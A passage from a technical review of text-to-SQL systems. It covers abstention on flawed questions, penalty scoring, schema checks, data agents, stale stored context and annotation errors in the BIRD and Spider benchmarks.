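| Prompt | Abstention score, flawed questions | Models noticed the flaw | SQL written for valid questions | Valid questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 17.7% | 31.9% | 98.8% | 71.3% |
| "May contain errors" | 63.5% | 67.2% | 90.3% | 65.2% |
| "Is flawed" | 93.6% | 93.1% | 52.3% | 39.9% |

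A warning made the models abstain more often, but they also rejected more valid questions. With the strongest wording, Qwen3.5-397B wrote SQL for only 0.4% of the valid questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview handled the milder warning best, with an abstention score of 70.6% on flawed questions while writing SQL for 99.5% of valid ones.

Newer models detect more flaws when given no warning. The detection rate rose from 28.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 49.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 26.1% for GPT-5.4 to 41.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But models do not always abstain when they detect a flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest abstention score without a warning, at 40.2%.

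One group of 200 questions closely resembles the case of the missing refund table. Lin and colleagues left these questions unchanged but removed 30% of the schema that each one needed. With the milder warning, the abstention score was 56.8% for this group, compared with 92.0% for questions that contradict themselves and 21.0% for ambiguous ones. They report results by type only for this prompt. Models probably abstain much less often on missing tables without a warning, since the average score for all types without one was only 17.7%.

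Of 8,000 examined responses in which a model had failed to handle the flaw properly, 72.6% relied on an assumption that nothing in the prompt supported, such as using one column in place of another. For example, one question asks how many serious allergies a patient has, but the database does not record how serious an allergy is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted allergies with the word "serious" or "severe" in their description. GPT-5.4 mentioned the missing information in its explanation but then counted all the patient's allergies, so a user who looked only at the number would not know that it included allergies of any severity. ChatGLM-5.1 declined to write a query.

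This sample left out the questions with a reduced schema, and the researchers did not count invented column names separately. The sample therefore can't show how often a missing table leads to an invented column rather than a substitute. Pillai's test gives some indication, since Claude Opus 4.8 invented no names even when the search had missed relevant tables.

Incomplete context can also make a model abstain needlessly. Asked when Rome hosted the Olympic Games, Claude Opus 5.5 declined because the few sample rows in its prompt did not include the city. The schema had all the columns the query needed, and the full table might have included Rome.

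Examples of unanswerable questions in the prompt may work better than warnings. *Query Carefully* reports that adding such examples did not reduce Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on answerable questions in a test on a cancer database.

### What a wrong answer costs

Ordinary execution accuracy scores both a wrong answer and a refusal as zero, so a system gains nothing by abstaining. In *TrustSQL*, Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024) propose a score that subtracts a penalty *c* for each wrong answer.

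| Question | Correct SQL | Wrong SQL | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | −*c* | 0 |
| Unanswerable | Impossible | −*c* | 1 |

Suppose that a question is answerable and the system's query has a probability *p* of being right. Answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so answering pays only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The system should answer only if its chance of being right is above 91% when *c* = 10, or above 50% when *c* = 1.

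The threshold is higher if the question might be unanswerable, because abstaining could then earn a point. Let *u* be the probability that the question is unanswerable and *r* the overall probability that the query is right. Answering pays only if

$$r > \frac{c+u}{1+c}$$

Since *r* is at most 1 − *u*, abstaining is the better choice whenever *u*, the chance that the question is unanswerable, exceeds 1/(*c* + 2). With *c* = 10, an 8.4% chance is enough.

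Lee and colleagues tested several systems on question sets in which half the questions were unanswerable. The table shows four results for flight information, with counts calculated from the reported scores. A perfect system would score 100.

| System | Correct answers, out of 476 answerable questions | Wrong SQL, out of all 952 questions | Score, *c* = 0 | Score, *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
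| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o screens the questions, GPT-3.5 writes the SQL | 376 | 87 | 88.9 | −2.5 |
| The same, but GPT-4o also checks the SQL | 43 | 3 | 54.5 | 51.4 |
| GPT-3.5 writes five queries and answers only if all agree | 164 | 24 | 66.2 | 41.0 |

The second system is by far the most useful if wrong answers carry no penalty, but with a penalty of 10 (*c* = 10), its 87 wrong answers cancel out everything it gets right. Checking the SQL removed almost all the wrong answers, but also nearly nine-tenths of the correct ones. At *c* = 10, no system did much better than always abstaining on any of the four sets of questions. These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably score higher.

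The checks also missed some substitutions. One question asks for the average "attendance capacity" of a set of shows, but the database records only how many people attended. The system returned the average attendance, 1,326.4, even though GPT-4o had checked both the question and the query.

The same rule gives a rough idea of when a warning in the prompt is worthwhile. The table shows the results for the averages from Lin and colleagues, with *c* = 1 and a maximum score of 1.

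| Prompt | 10% of questions flawed | 50% of questions flawed |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| "May contain errors" | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| "Is flawed" | 0.33 | 0.57 |

If few questions are flawed, the mild warning does best, because the strong one makes the model reject too many valid questions. With *c* = 10, all three prompts score below zero in both cases, so a system with such a high penalty for mistakes would need further checks before it answered.

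### Checking the names

A system can check the names in a query while the model is writing it, before the query runs, or by running it and reading the error message.

| Check | What it guarantees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | The query follows SQL grammar and, if the parser has the schema, uses only real names | A real column with the wrong meaning |
| Catalogue check | Every reference the program can resolve exists | The same, and any reference it cannot resolve |
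| Running and repairing | If a repair succeeds, the query runs | Any wrong result that causes no error |

A language model writes a query one token at a time, choosing from tens of thousands of possible tokens. *PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) added a parser that rejects any token that cannot lead to a valid query. If the model has written `FROM ord AS o WHERE o.` and is about to add `refunded = 0`, a parser with access to the schema blocks `refunded`, because `ord` has no such column, but allows `sts` or `ord_dt`. This method improved the results of T5, an early language model that Scholak and colleagues had trained to write SQL, from passable to the best at the time on Spider.

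Systems still use constrained decoding. *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (2026), for example, applies it to questions that users ask repeatedly. But when the context is incomplete and the model can't abstain, a parser that blocks an invented refund column forces the model to use a real column or leave out refunds. *Never the Number* (2026) points out that PICARD guarantees valid SQL but not that the query answers the user's question.

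The second method checks a finished query. A program finds the tables in the `FROM` and `JOIN` clauses and records which alias stands for which table. It then looks up each column in the database's catalogue. In the invented query for net revenue, `o` stands for `ord`, so the program looks for `refund_amt` among the columns of `ord` and does not find it.

SAL, the system that Mishra and colleagues tested on an Oracle database, works this way. It processes a question in four steps.

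1. When the system starts, it reads the names of all tables and columns from the live catalogue, so nobody has to maintain a description by hand.
2. It matches the question against a list of keywords for each table and adds the tables that join to the matches. If too few tables match a question that looks complex, it uses the full schema.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a query, and a program checks each column that has a table alias in front of it.
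4. The program corrects simple mistakes itself, such as changing `O.ORDERDATE` to `O.O_ORDERDATE`. For other invalid names, it sends the model a list of the errors and the table's real columns, and the model tries again up to twice.

The table shows the results for 500 questions. The earlier version of SAL used a simpler keyword match.

| Schema in the prompt | Failed to run | Ran, wrong result | Correct |
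|---|---|---|---|
| None | 488 | 1 | 11 |
| Hand-written description | 25 | 165 | 310 |
| SAL, earlier version | 25 | 183 | 292 |
| SAL | 13 | 174 | 313 |

When the model was given the schema, no queries failed to run, and correct answers rose from 11 to 313. Queries that ran but returned a wrong result also rose, from 1 to 174, because without a schema most queries had failed before they could return any result.

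The earlier version sometimes left out tables that a question needed. It had the same number of failed queries as the hand-written description but 18 more wrong results. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it is consistent with models writing queries from the tables they are given, even when a needed table is missing.

The check contributed 37 of SAL's correct answers. The program corrected 22 of those queries, and the model corrected the other 15 on a further attempt. But SAL got 276 answers right on the first attempt, compared with 310 for the hand-written description, so the check roughly made up for the answers lost by choosing tables automatically. SAL's main advantage is that it updates its schema without manual work.

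Mishra and colleagues calculate that SAL eliminated 98.7% of schema hallucinations. This figure compares SAL with a prompt that has no schema, and it depends on a sample of 50 failed queries. The hand-written description alone had prevented most of the failures.

SAL might also perform worse in other settings. The researchers wrote the keyword lists and the 500 test questions themselves, for a database of eight tables whose names they knew. They then adjusted the system's thresholds on those same questions. They rate their knowledge of the schema and the use of a single schema as serious threats to the results. They also tested only one model and ran each version once.

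The program doesn't check columns that have no alias or whose alias stands for an inner query. In the correct Bavarian query, `r` stands for the inner query that adds up refunds, so the program would not check `r.refunded`, though the database would reject an invented column there. The program would also miss the mistake in the earlier query for customers with refunds, which the database runs even though `rfnd` has no `cust_id` column.

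Even a complete name check can't determine whether `amt_gr` is the right column for net revenue. That requires the company's definition of net revenue, which a program can enforce only if someone has written it down.

### Repairing a query after an error

Sending the database's error message back to the model works well for missing quotation marks or a misspelled name, because the prompt contains what the model needs to correct them.

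Returning database errors to the model works less well when the prompt lacks a table the question needs. Suppose the database reports that `o.refund_amt` does not exist, and the system replies with the real columns of `ord`: `ord_id`, `cust_id`, `ord_dt`, `amt_gr` and `sts`, none of which contains refunds. The easiest way for the model to make the query run is to delete `- o.refund_amt`, which turns an obvious error into a plausible total of 900 euros that ignores refunds.

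It is unclear how often a retry produces a query that runs but gives a wrong result. Mishra and colleagues report that 15 answers became correct after the model tried again, but they don't report how many other retries ended this way. A system that counts only failed queries would record both kinds of retry as successful repairs.

The repair prompt can reduce this risk by letting the model reply that the listed columns do not contain what the question needs. The system can also search the whole catalogue for the invented name before it asks for a new query. A search for `refund_amt` would probably find `rfnd` if that table's description mentions refunds. AutoLink uses error messages in a similar way.

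## Do agents that explore the database still need supplied context?

Agents that explore the database still need supplied context for anything the database does not record. An agent can find table names, join keys and stored values by itself, so supplying them mainly saves time. But it can't tell from the data which of two revenue definitions a company uses. In a test from September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 37% of hard questions correctly by exploring a payments database, and 77% when it could also look up the rules for fees.

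### How an agent answers a question

In one-pass RAG, the system searches once and writes one query, perhaps retrying after an error. A data agent is a model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as listing the tables or running a small query, reads the result, and repeats until it has an answer. AutoLink used a loop like this to select columns, whereas a data agent uses it for the whole task. An agent can still use retrieval, since one of its actions can be a search of stored notes.

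For the Bavarian question, an agent might work like this.

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| List the tables | `cust`, `ord` and `rfnd` |
| Describe each table | The columns and keys |
| `SELECT DISTINCT rgn_cd FROM cust` | BY and HH, so Bavaria is probably BY |
| `SELECT DISTINCT sts FROM ord` | completed and cancelled |
| Run a trial query that joins all three tables | 1,220 euros |
| Count the rows and the orders behind that total | Three rows but only two orders, because order 104 has two refunds |
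| Add up the refunds for each order first, then run the query again | 820 euros |

A prompt with only the schema would not have revealed the region codes or the double counting. *APEX-SQL* calls this limitation blindness to the data's distribution.

Now suppose that the finance department subtracts refunds when it calculates net revenue and gets 820 euros, while the sales department uses the same term for completed orders before refunds and gets 900. The database supports both figures equally well, so further queries can't show which definition to use. The agent might find the answer in a finance report or a vetted query, but only if someone has written one.

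### What agents find without help

The Data Agent Benchmark (DAB), from *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), tests how well agents handle untidy company data. Ma, Shankar and colleagues interviewed six companies that were building data agents, then wrote 104 questions on 17 datasets that reproduce the problems those companies described. Every question needs data from at least two databases. The same book might be identified as `bid_123` in one and `bref_123` in the other, and its language might appear only in free text.

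The researchers gave three agents descriptions of the databases and a file of hints, which defined some specialist terms and explained how the researchers had altered the data. They then removed the hints, and finally the descriptions. The table shows average accuracy over five attempts at each question.

| Context supplied | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and hints | 48% | 57% | 52% |
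| Descriptions only | 50% | 58% | 48% |
| Neither | 43% | 55% | 47% |

Removing all this context lowered accuracy by no more than five points. The agents took three to nine more actions per attempt and recovered most of what they needed.

The hints sometimes did harm. On one question about customer records, an agent found the right answer, then read a hint about damaged keys that applied to other questions and changed its answer to a wrong one. But on US government spending data, the hints were necessary. Without them, the agents never noticed the damaged keys, so they explored less and returned wrong answers.

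Exploration also depends on the agent revising its plan in response to what it finds. In *Evals for Data Agents*, a note on a talk about DAB, Husain (2026) reports that agents often wrote a plan first and kept to it after the data had contradicted it.

Although 62% of DAB's questions require specialist knowledge, at least some of it is public. For example, a model may have learned in training that share price volatility should be calculated from prices adjusted for splits and dividends. The small effect of removing context is therefore weak evidence about whether agents need to be given definitions that exist only inside one company.

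Exploring a database can also lead an agent to use tables it doesn't need. In *Sophrosyne*, Jivrajani, Alagappan and Ganesan (2026) gave three models 157 questions and let them inspect tables one at a time. The agents inspected up to 65% more tables than the reference queries used, and sometimes included the irrelevant ones in their SQL. A higher reasoning setting made almost no difference.

The researchers then had the system also return a list of probably irrelevant tables whenever an agent looked up which tables existed. Accuracy rose by 1.3 to 3.8 percentage points, or two to six questions. A perfect list, derived from the reference queries, raised it by 3.8 to 7.0 points. Some extra inspection is unavoidable because an agent often has to read a table's description to rule it out.

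### Rules that the data does not contain

In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, Ye (2026) tested agents on questions that depend on private rules, taken from DABStep, a benchmark that the payments company Adyen built with Hugging Face. The benchmark has 138,236 transactions, a table of fee rules and a manual that explains how the rules apply.

In one question, the agent has to find the average fee for a credit transaction of 50 euros. Some fee rules have an empty `is_credit` field, which, according to the manual, means that the rule applies to all transactions. An agent can't learn this by sampling the table, and a model that sees only the table tends to read the empty field as "unknown". Filtering on `is_credit = true` leaves out those rules and gives 0.353053 instead of the correct 0.352294.

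Ye compared four set-ups:

- Schema only: the agent can list tables, describe them and run SQL.
- Empty rulebook: the agent also has tools for looking up definitions and an instruction to use them, but every definition is blank.
- Manual in the prompt: the agent has the schema tools, and its prompt contains the whole manual, about 22,000 characters.
- Full rulebook: the agent can look up definitions that Ye wrote from the manual.

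The table shows accuracy on the hard questions.

| Set-up | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 13.9% | 22.6% | 22.9% | 37.0% |
| Empty rulebook | 19.3% | 22.6% | 38.0% | 51.2% |
| Manual in the prompt | 22.9% | 42.9% | 23.8% | 50.3% |
| Full rulebook | 55.1% | 56.6% | 68.4% | 77.4% |

Filling in the blank definitions raised every model's score by 26 to 36 points. The tools and the instruction to look things up had a smaller effect and helped the two stronger models most.

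The rulebook also did much better than the manual in the prompt. Ye attributes this to the agent fetching one rule when it needs it instead of having to find it in a long text. That may explain part of the difference, but the rulebook also contained information missing from the manual. In the fee table's list fields, an empty list also means "applies to all", which the manual doesn't mention. Ye worked this out from the data and added it to the rulebook. Reversing that one rule changes the answer to 87 of the 97 questions in the most affected group. Ye did not test a rulebook without such additions.

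Stronger models needed less help applying the rules they were given. Ye turned the rulebook into database views, which gave the right answer to all 176 questions they covered. When models used the rulebook to write their own SQL for the same questions, GPT-5.6 Sol got 94.9% right and GLM-5.3 Flash got 60.8%. On questions that needed further reasoning, such as finding the cheapest option, GPT-5.6 Sol got only 56.1% right.

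The rulebook helped only with questions about fees, the subject it covers. Of the 332 hard questions, 294 concern fees. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 14 of the other 38 correctly with the schema alone and 11 with the rulebook. Ye ran each set-up only once per model, but the main gains are far too large to be due to chance.

### General and specialised agents

A specialised data agent follows steps its designers chose, such as writing several candidate queries and picking the best. A general coding agent has only a command line, files and a loop. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using three OpenAI models: o3 (early 2025), GPT-5 (mid-2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026).

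They tested the agents on a 54-question version of DAB and on TAG-Bench, a set of questions that Biswal and colleagues adapted from BIRD and that need judgement or outside knowledge. On TAG-Bench, the specialised agent was more accurate and used fewer tokens with o3. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the general agent was more accurate and used fewer tokens, and it was about as accurate as pipelines that experts had written by hand. On DAB, the general agent scored more than 35 points higher with GPT-5.6 Sol than with o3, while using less than half as many tokens and about a quarter as many turns. It also beat the specialised agent on DAB with the newest model.

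The TAG-Bench comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialised agent, Agentar-Scale-SQL. Its full code is not public, so Patel and colleagues rebuilt it from a published prompt and added one round of correction. Their version lacks the parts that generate several queries and select among them. The DAB result is more reliable because they ran the published code of a different system, DeepEye.

Databricks' *Why A Frontier Data Agent Outperforms General Coding Agents* reports the opposite result. In July 2026, the company compared its data agent, Genie Code, with three unnamed general coding agents. The agents used similar models and had 20 minutes for each of 401 tasks from Databricks employees' work.

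| Agent | Average cost per task | Accuracy | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie Code | $0.55 | 76.6% | $0.72 |
| Agent X | $1.09 | 72.1% | $1.51 |
| Agent Y | $0.91 | 55.9% | $1.63 |
| Agent Z | $1.16 | 56.1% | $2.07 |

Genie Code solved 18 more tasks than the best general agent. The other two agents ran out of time on many tasks, often because they ran slow queries on very large tables. Databricks sells Genie Code, and the tasks came from sessions in which people were already using it, so the tasks may favor it.

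The tasks also differ from those in Patel and colleagues' test, where each DAB question comes with a handful of named databases. Databricks' workspace has hundreds of thousands of tables, notebooks and dashboards, and the hardest tasks do not name the ones to use. Genie Code could search all of these by meaning and had a stored memory of the tables and business logic that people rely on, whereas the general agents had to explore. Genie Code's lead may therefore come from that stored context rather than from a specialised design. If so, the two tests' results are compatible, but Databricks did not check this by giving a general agent the same search and memory.

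### Context files that agents write

Patel and colleagues also examined why the general agent failed. With GPT-5.6 Sol, more than 60% of failures came from misreading the task, using the wrong source or field, or mismatching identifiers. The researchers conclude that newer models mainly lack knowledge of the particular data rather than reasoning ability.

GPT-5.6 Sol classified these failures itself. Ma and colleagues' analysis of DAB found different causes, attributing 57% of wrong answers to faulty implementation, 31% to a wrong plan and only 11% to choosing the wrong data. The studies used different models, but much of the disagreement could come from how they categorized errors. If an agent reports gross revenue as net, Patel and colleagues would classify the error as a misread task, while Ma and colleagues would classify it as a wrong plan. The labels are also rough. Ma and colleagues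 used GPT-5 to assign theirs, and a person who checked 30 agreed completely with 20.

To test whether stored knowledge helps, Patel and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write context files in advance. The model could study 12 sample questions, one from each dataset, with records of earlier attempts to answer them. The researchers then added each file to the prompt for the other 42 questions.

| Purpose of the file | Size | Time and cost to write | Effect on the 42 questions |
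|---|---|---|---|
| Improve accuracy | 2.5 KB | 165 seconds, $1.09 | 19 points more accurate, but slower |
| Reduce delay | 2.3 KB | 155 seconds, $1.13 | Faster than with the accuracy file, slower than with no file |
| Record the schema | 162 KB | 57 minutes, $9.60 | Much less exploration, slightly less accurate |

The accuracy file contains no facts about the databases. The researchers told the model to leave out dataset names and write only general working rules. Its rules include checking whether an entity has repeated rows, testing how many keys match before relying on a join, and looking for ties at the cutoff of a ranking. For the Bavarian question, an agent following these rules could catch the double-counted order that gives 1,220 euros, but the rules couldn't help it choose between 820 and 900.

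The 19-point gain therefore only weakly supports the claim that agents mainly lack knowledge of their data. The file with facts about the data was the one that lowered accuracy. The gain suggests that even a strong model benefits from a short checklist based on its own past mistakes.

Patel and colleagues suggest two reasons for that decline. The agent may have relied on the schema file when it should have checked the database, which is consistent with the drop in exploration. The file may also have fitted the 12 sample questions too closely. Overfitting seems less likely to be the main cause, because the agent wrote the file after a broad search of the databases, and the accuracy file came from the same 12 samples.

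The file's length is another possible cause. The 162 KB file is roughly 40,000 tokens and covers 12 datasets, so most of it is irrelevant to any one question. Irrelevant columns can distract a model. Retrieving only the part about the relevant dataset might have avoided the problem, but the researchers did not try this.

A gain of 19 points on 42 questions is about eight more correct answers. All 42 questions concern the same databases as the samples, so the test doesn't show whether the rules would help on other databases.

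### Agents inside companies

OpenAI's in-house agent combines exploration with retrieval. *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) described it in January, when it ran on GPT-5.2 and covered 70,000 datasets. Many of these were almost alike, differing, for instance, in whether they included logged-out users. The agent draws on six layers of context, which are applied to the Bavarian question in the last column of the table.

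| Layer | Content | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Table usage | Schema, links between tables, past queries | People usually join `ord` to `cust` on `cust_id` |
| Human annotations | Experts' descriptions and warnings | `amt_gr` is the amount before refunds |
| Code | What the program that creates a table puts in it | `ord` leaves out orders placed by phone |
| Company documents | Chat messages, reports, definitions | Finance subtracts refunds from net revenue |
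| Memory | Corrections from earlier conversations | "Third quarter" means July to September |
| Live queries | The current contents of the database | `rgn_cd` contains BY and HH |

Every day, a program combines the first three layers into searchable descriptions. For each question, the agent retrieves the most relevant descriptions, and it queries the database directly when a description is missing or out of date.

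Memory mostly supplies details that neither the schema nor the documents make obvious, such as the exact text that identifies one experiment in the data. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the agent used memory to answer a question about daily users of an image feature in 82 seconds. Without memory, it was still working after more than 22 minutes. *Beyond Context Windows* (2026) gives broader evidence that this kind of memory helps. In three domains, storing the results of earlier data searches improved later searches compared with using table descriptions alone.

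By May 2026, the agent ran on GPT-5.5 and covered 90,000 datasets, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, based on an interview with the platform's head, Emma Tang. Retrieving from all past queries did not work because most were one-off explorations. Results improved when the team ranked queries by trustworthiness, with those behind popular dashboards at the top. The team also cut the number of tools from about 40 to 13, because the model kept confusing similar ones, and replaced step-by-step instructions with general goals.

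Anthropic reports that Claude handles 95% of the company's business analytics queries with about 95% accuracy. According to InfoQ (2026), accuracy on the company's own test rose from 21% to over 95% after the data team wrote down its business context and methods in "skill" files. Access to raw past SQL queries added less than one point, according to CS145's *Case Study 1.3*, a university course page. This is consistent with OpenAI's experience with unranked queries. Both companies sell the models they describe, and outsiders can't check the figures.

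An unnamed company with far more tables started with one-pass RAG, according to a talk by its data team published as Huxiu's *从AI取数到智能分析* (2026). The first version, from 2024, indexed about a million recently used tables, retrieved the closest ones and had a model write the SQL in one step. Execution accuracy was below 40% on a simplified test of about 50 questions, and only 50% to 60% of the queries had valid syntax. The search confused tables that differed in small details, the prompts lacked business rules, and the model invented columns.

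The team replaced this version with a group of agents that narrow the search in stages. For a question about yesterday's sales in Southeast Asia, they first choose a business area, which reduces a million tables to a few hundred, and then pick a few candidate tables. The user confirms each choice before the agents load the full column descriptions. If several sales metrics fit the question, the agents ask which one the user means. They can therefore get a definition that is missing from both the data and the documents, if the user knows it.

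The team later added a semantic layer for complex metrics and reports that the layer raised accuracy further. Simple exploratory questions still go to a model that writes SQL directly.

### How stored context goes stale

Suppose that in October 2026 the invented company starts recording refunds in a new table, `crd`, but leaves `rfnd` in place. A stored note still lists `rfnd` as the source of refunds. An agent that trusts the note will find no refunds for the fourth quarter and report gross revenue as net. If the company had deleted `rfnd`, the query would have failed and the agent would have looked for a replacement.

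In a similar case at OpenAI, an employee asked why use of one product feature had fallen in December 2025. The agent traced the fall to a logging fault that began on 13 November. The old usage records had gone empty, and a newer type of record had since become the correct source. An agent with only an old description of the data could have reported the fall as real.

Patel and colleagues point out that one change can invalidate notes that have no recorded link to it. The note on `rfnd` is easy to find by name, but a stored summary such as "Bavarian customers rarely return goods" might depend on the same table without mentioning it. They outline three policies, which they have not tested:

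- Check all context before any agent uses it, which suits regulatory reports.
- Let updates spread gradually, which is cheaper but leaves some agents with old information for a while.
- Recheck a note only when an agent retrieves it.

Regenerating everything is simple for a small collection but slow for a large one. Every night, OpenAI has an AI coding agent read the programs that create its tables, in batches of 100 to 200 tables, at 5 to 10 minutes per table. If the agent processes the tables within a batch in parallel and the batches one after another, covering all 90,000 tables would take between 38 and 150 hours. Xu and colleagues' diagram of this process starts with popular tables only.

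Some changes, such as a new rule on refunds, never appear in code or data, so a person has to record them. CorralData reports that when Anthropic relaxed this upkeep, the accuracy of its in-house system fell from 95% to 65% in a month. CorralData sells analytics software, so it has an interest in making in-house systems look hard to maintain.

GitHub's *How we built an internal data analytics agent* describes a safeguard for updates to the stored context. Before a proposed change takes effect, a program tests the agent on questions with known answers. This catches edits that cause wrong answers, but not notes that become wrong because the company has changed. The known answers can also become outdated. If they still follow an old refund rule, for example, a correct new definition will fail the test.

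## How far can the reported accuracy figures be trusted?

Reported accuracy is a rough guide at best. Experts who audited two widely used benchmarks found errors in more than half the questions they examined. When they corrected a sample, some systems moved nine places in the ranking. A leaderboard score also doesn't show how much of a system's success comes from retrieval. Tests that change only the context, with the same model and questions, are more reliable.

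### Where the scores stand

The best score on BIRD's leaderboard rose from about 70% in 2024 to 82% in summer 2026, according to Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL*. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 reach the mid-80s, apparently on corrected versions of some questions. Human experts scored 92.96%.

In May 2026, the top score on Lei and colleagues' Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard was 90.31%, from a system called Native mini. DAIL-SQL with GPT-4o scored 2.20%. Better context can't explain the whole gap, because the entries also use different models and agent loops. Other entries on the leaderboard show how much the model and the agent loop each matter.

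| Model | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | DAIL-SQL | 2.20% |
| GPT-4o | Spider-Agent | 12.98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Spider-Agent | 10.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AutoLink | 54.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DSR-SQL | 63.80% |
| o1-preview | ReFoRCE | 31.26% |
| o3 | ReFoRCE | 62.89% |

Replacing o1-preview with o3 doubled ReFoRCE's score. DeepSeek-R1 scored six times as high in DSR-SQL as in Spider-Agent, a general agent for testing models on this benchmark.

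Reported accuracy also depends on the number of attempts allowed per question. *FlexSQL* (2026) compares three agents that all use the open model gpt-oss-120b. With one attempt per question, DSR-SQL scored 33.27%, ReFoRCE 44.12% and FlexSQL 55.15%. With eight attempts and a majority vote, DSR-SQL rose to 50.37% and overtook ReFoRCE, which scored 48.90%. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because each agent gathers its own context.

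Google Cloud reported 76.13% on BIRD's single-model track, which restricts retrieval and agent frameworks. The difference between that and 82% doesn't measure the value of retrieval either, because the scores come from different models.

### Errors in the benchmarks

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection of 498 distinct questions from BIRD's development set, and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow whose gold SQL is public.

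An agent running on OpenAI's o3 first tested each gold query against the database and reported any problems. Two researchers then independently checked every flagged question, and all four researchers discussed any disagreements. They also looked for similar errors elsewhere in the same databases and added 161 errors in BIRD that the company Arcwise had already found.

| Type of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
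|---|---|---|---|
| SQL contradicts the question | 77 | 37 | Gives a map function latitude and longitude in the wrong order |
| SQL misreads the data or schema | 152 | 44 | Includes school districts in a question about schools |
| Wrong specialist knowledge | 28 | 9 | Includes kindergarten in "grades 1 through 12" |
| Ambiguous question | 78 | 18 | Asks for the "doctor's diagnosis", which is in two tables |
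| Questions with at least one error | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) | |

The error about school districts also affects the supplied context. The column that separates schools from districts has the label "unuseful" in BIRD's documentation, so a model that relied on the description would make the same mistake as the annotator.

These rates depend on how strict the auditors are. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a separate review that corrected 412 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set, or about 27%. For Spider 2.0-Snow, a shorter paper by Jin, Choi and colleagues reports a rate of 66.1% instead of 62.8%. The Spider 2.0 team revised its gold queries in October 2025, after the audit, so the current rate may be lower.

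Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, then tested 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions. Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second place to eleventh.

The rankings before and after correction had a correlation of only 0.32. With 16 systems, that estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be as high as about 0.7. Small differences on 100 questions can also reorder systems with similar scores. But changing the test alone raised CHESS's score by 19 points, which is too much to dismiss.

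Some systems may have scored well by repeating the annotators' mistakes. CodeS-15B's accuracy fell from 56% to 52%, partly because it had left out `DISTINCT` in two counting questions, just as the original gold queries had. Example queries retrieved from BIRD's training set could lead a model to make the same mistake, although Jin and colleagues did not test this.

### What a score near 90% can mean

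Suppose that a share *e* of the gold results are wrong. If a system answers a share *a* of the sound questions correctly and matches a share *m* of the wrong gold results, its score is

$$S = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

A system that always gave the right answer would still lose points on every question whose gold SQL returns a wrong result. In one corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev, the auditors changed the gold SQL for 80 questions (16.1%) and left the wording of the questions unchanged. If all 80 changes affected the result, a perfect system would score 83.9% on the original. To score 90%, a system would have to reproduce at least 38% of the wrong results.

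BIRD's leaderboard uses a hidden test set whose error rate is unknown. If the rate is similar there, 82% is close to the most an accurate system could score. The human score of 92.96% would then be hard to explain unless many faulty queries happen to return the right result or the human experts followed the annotators' conventions. Alternatively, the hidden set may have fewer errors.

The top score on Spider 2.0-Snow raises the same problem. A system can score 90% on a test with errors in 63% of its questions only if it matches the expected result for most of the faulty ones. Some errors don't change the result, and the revision of October 2025 may have removed others. But the expected results have been public since December 2024, so developers can adjust a system until it matches them. In seven of the audited questions, for example, an answer counts as correct only if the query removes quotation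 marks, which the question doesn't ask for. A high score could therefore reflect this kind of tuning, although this doesn't show that any particular team did it.

Errors in training data have a more direct effect. Experts checked about 2,500 questions from BIRD's training set in two to four rounds for *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026). They found at least one error in 61.1% of the questions and a wrong gold query in 52.1%. They released the corrected set as BIRD-Platinum.

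The o3 reviewer caught only 24.5% of the errors in this set. If it missed a similar share in Mini-Dev, the 52.8% error rate there is too low. But it found 138 of the 161 errors that Arcwise's experts had identified in Mini-Dev, so it may have missed a much smaller share there.

Zhu and colleagues then trained the open model Kimi-K2.6 by rewarding it for correct queries. Training on BIRD-Platinum raised its accuracy on corrected test questions by 5 to 7 points. Training on the original set, which is almost four times as large, lowered it by the same amount. With further changes to the rewards, the model reached 93.8% on the fully corrected Mini-Dev.

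That figure is close to the human score, but the human experts answered the original test questions, so the two aren't directly comparable. Largely the same team corrected both the training and the test questions, so the model may have learned the team's conventions on ties and duplicates. That can't be the whole explanation, because training another model on BIRD-Platinum instead of the original set also raised its scores on parts of Spider 2.0 by 12 to 14 points.

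### A wrong query that matches by chance

Execution accuracy can count a wrong query as correct even when the gold query is right. Suppose a model answers the question about Bavarian net revenue but forgets to restrict the dates to the third quarter. On the sample data, the query still returns the correct 820 euros, because every Bavarian order happens to fall between July and September. A completed Bavarian order from June would expose the mistake.

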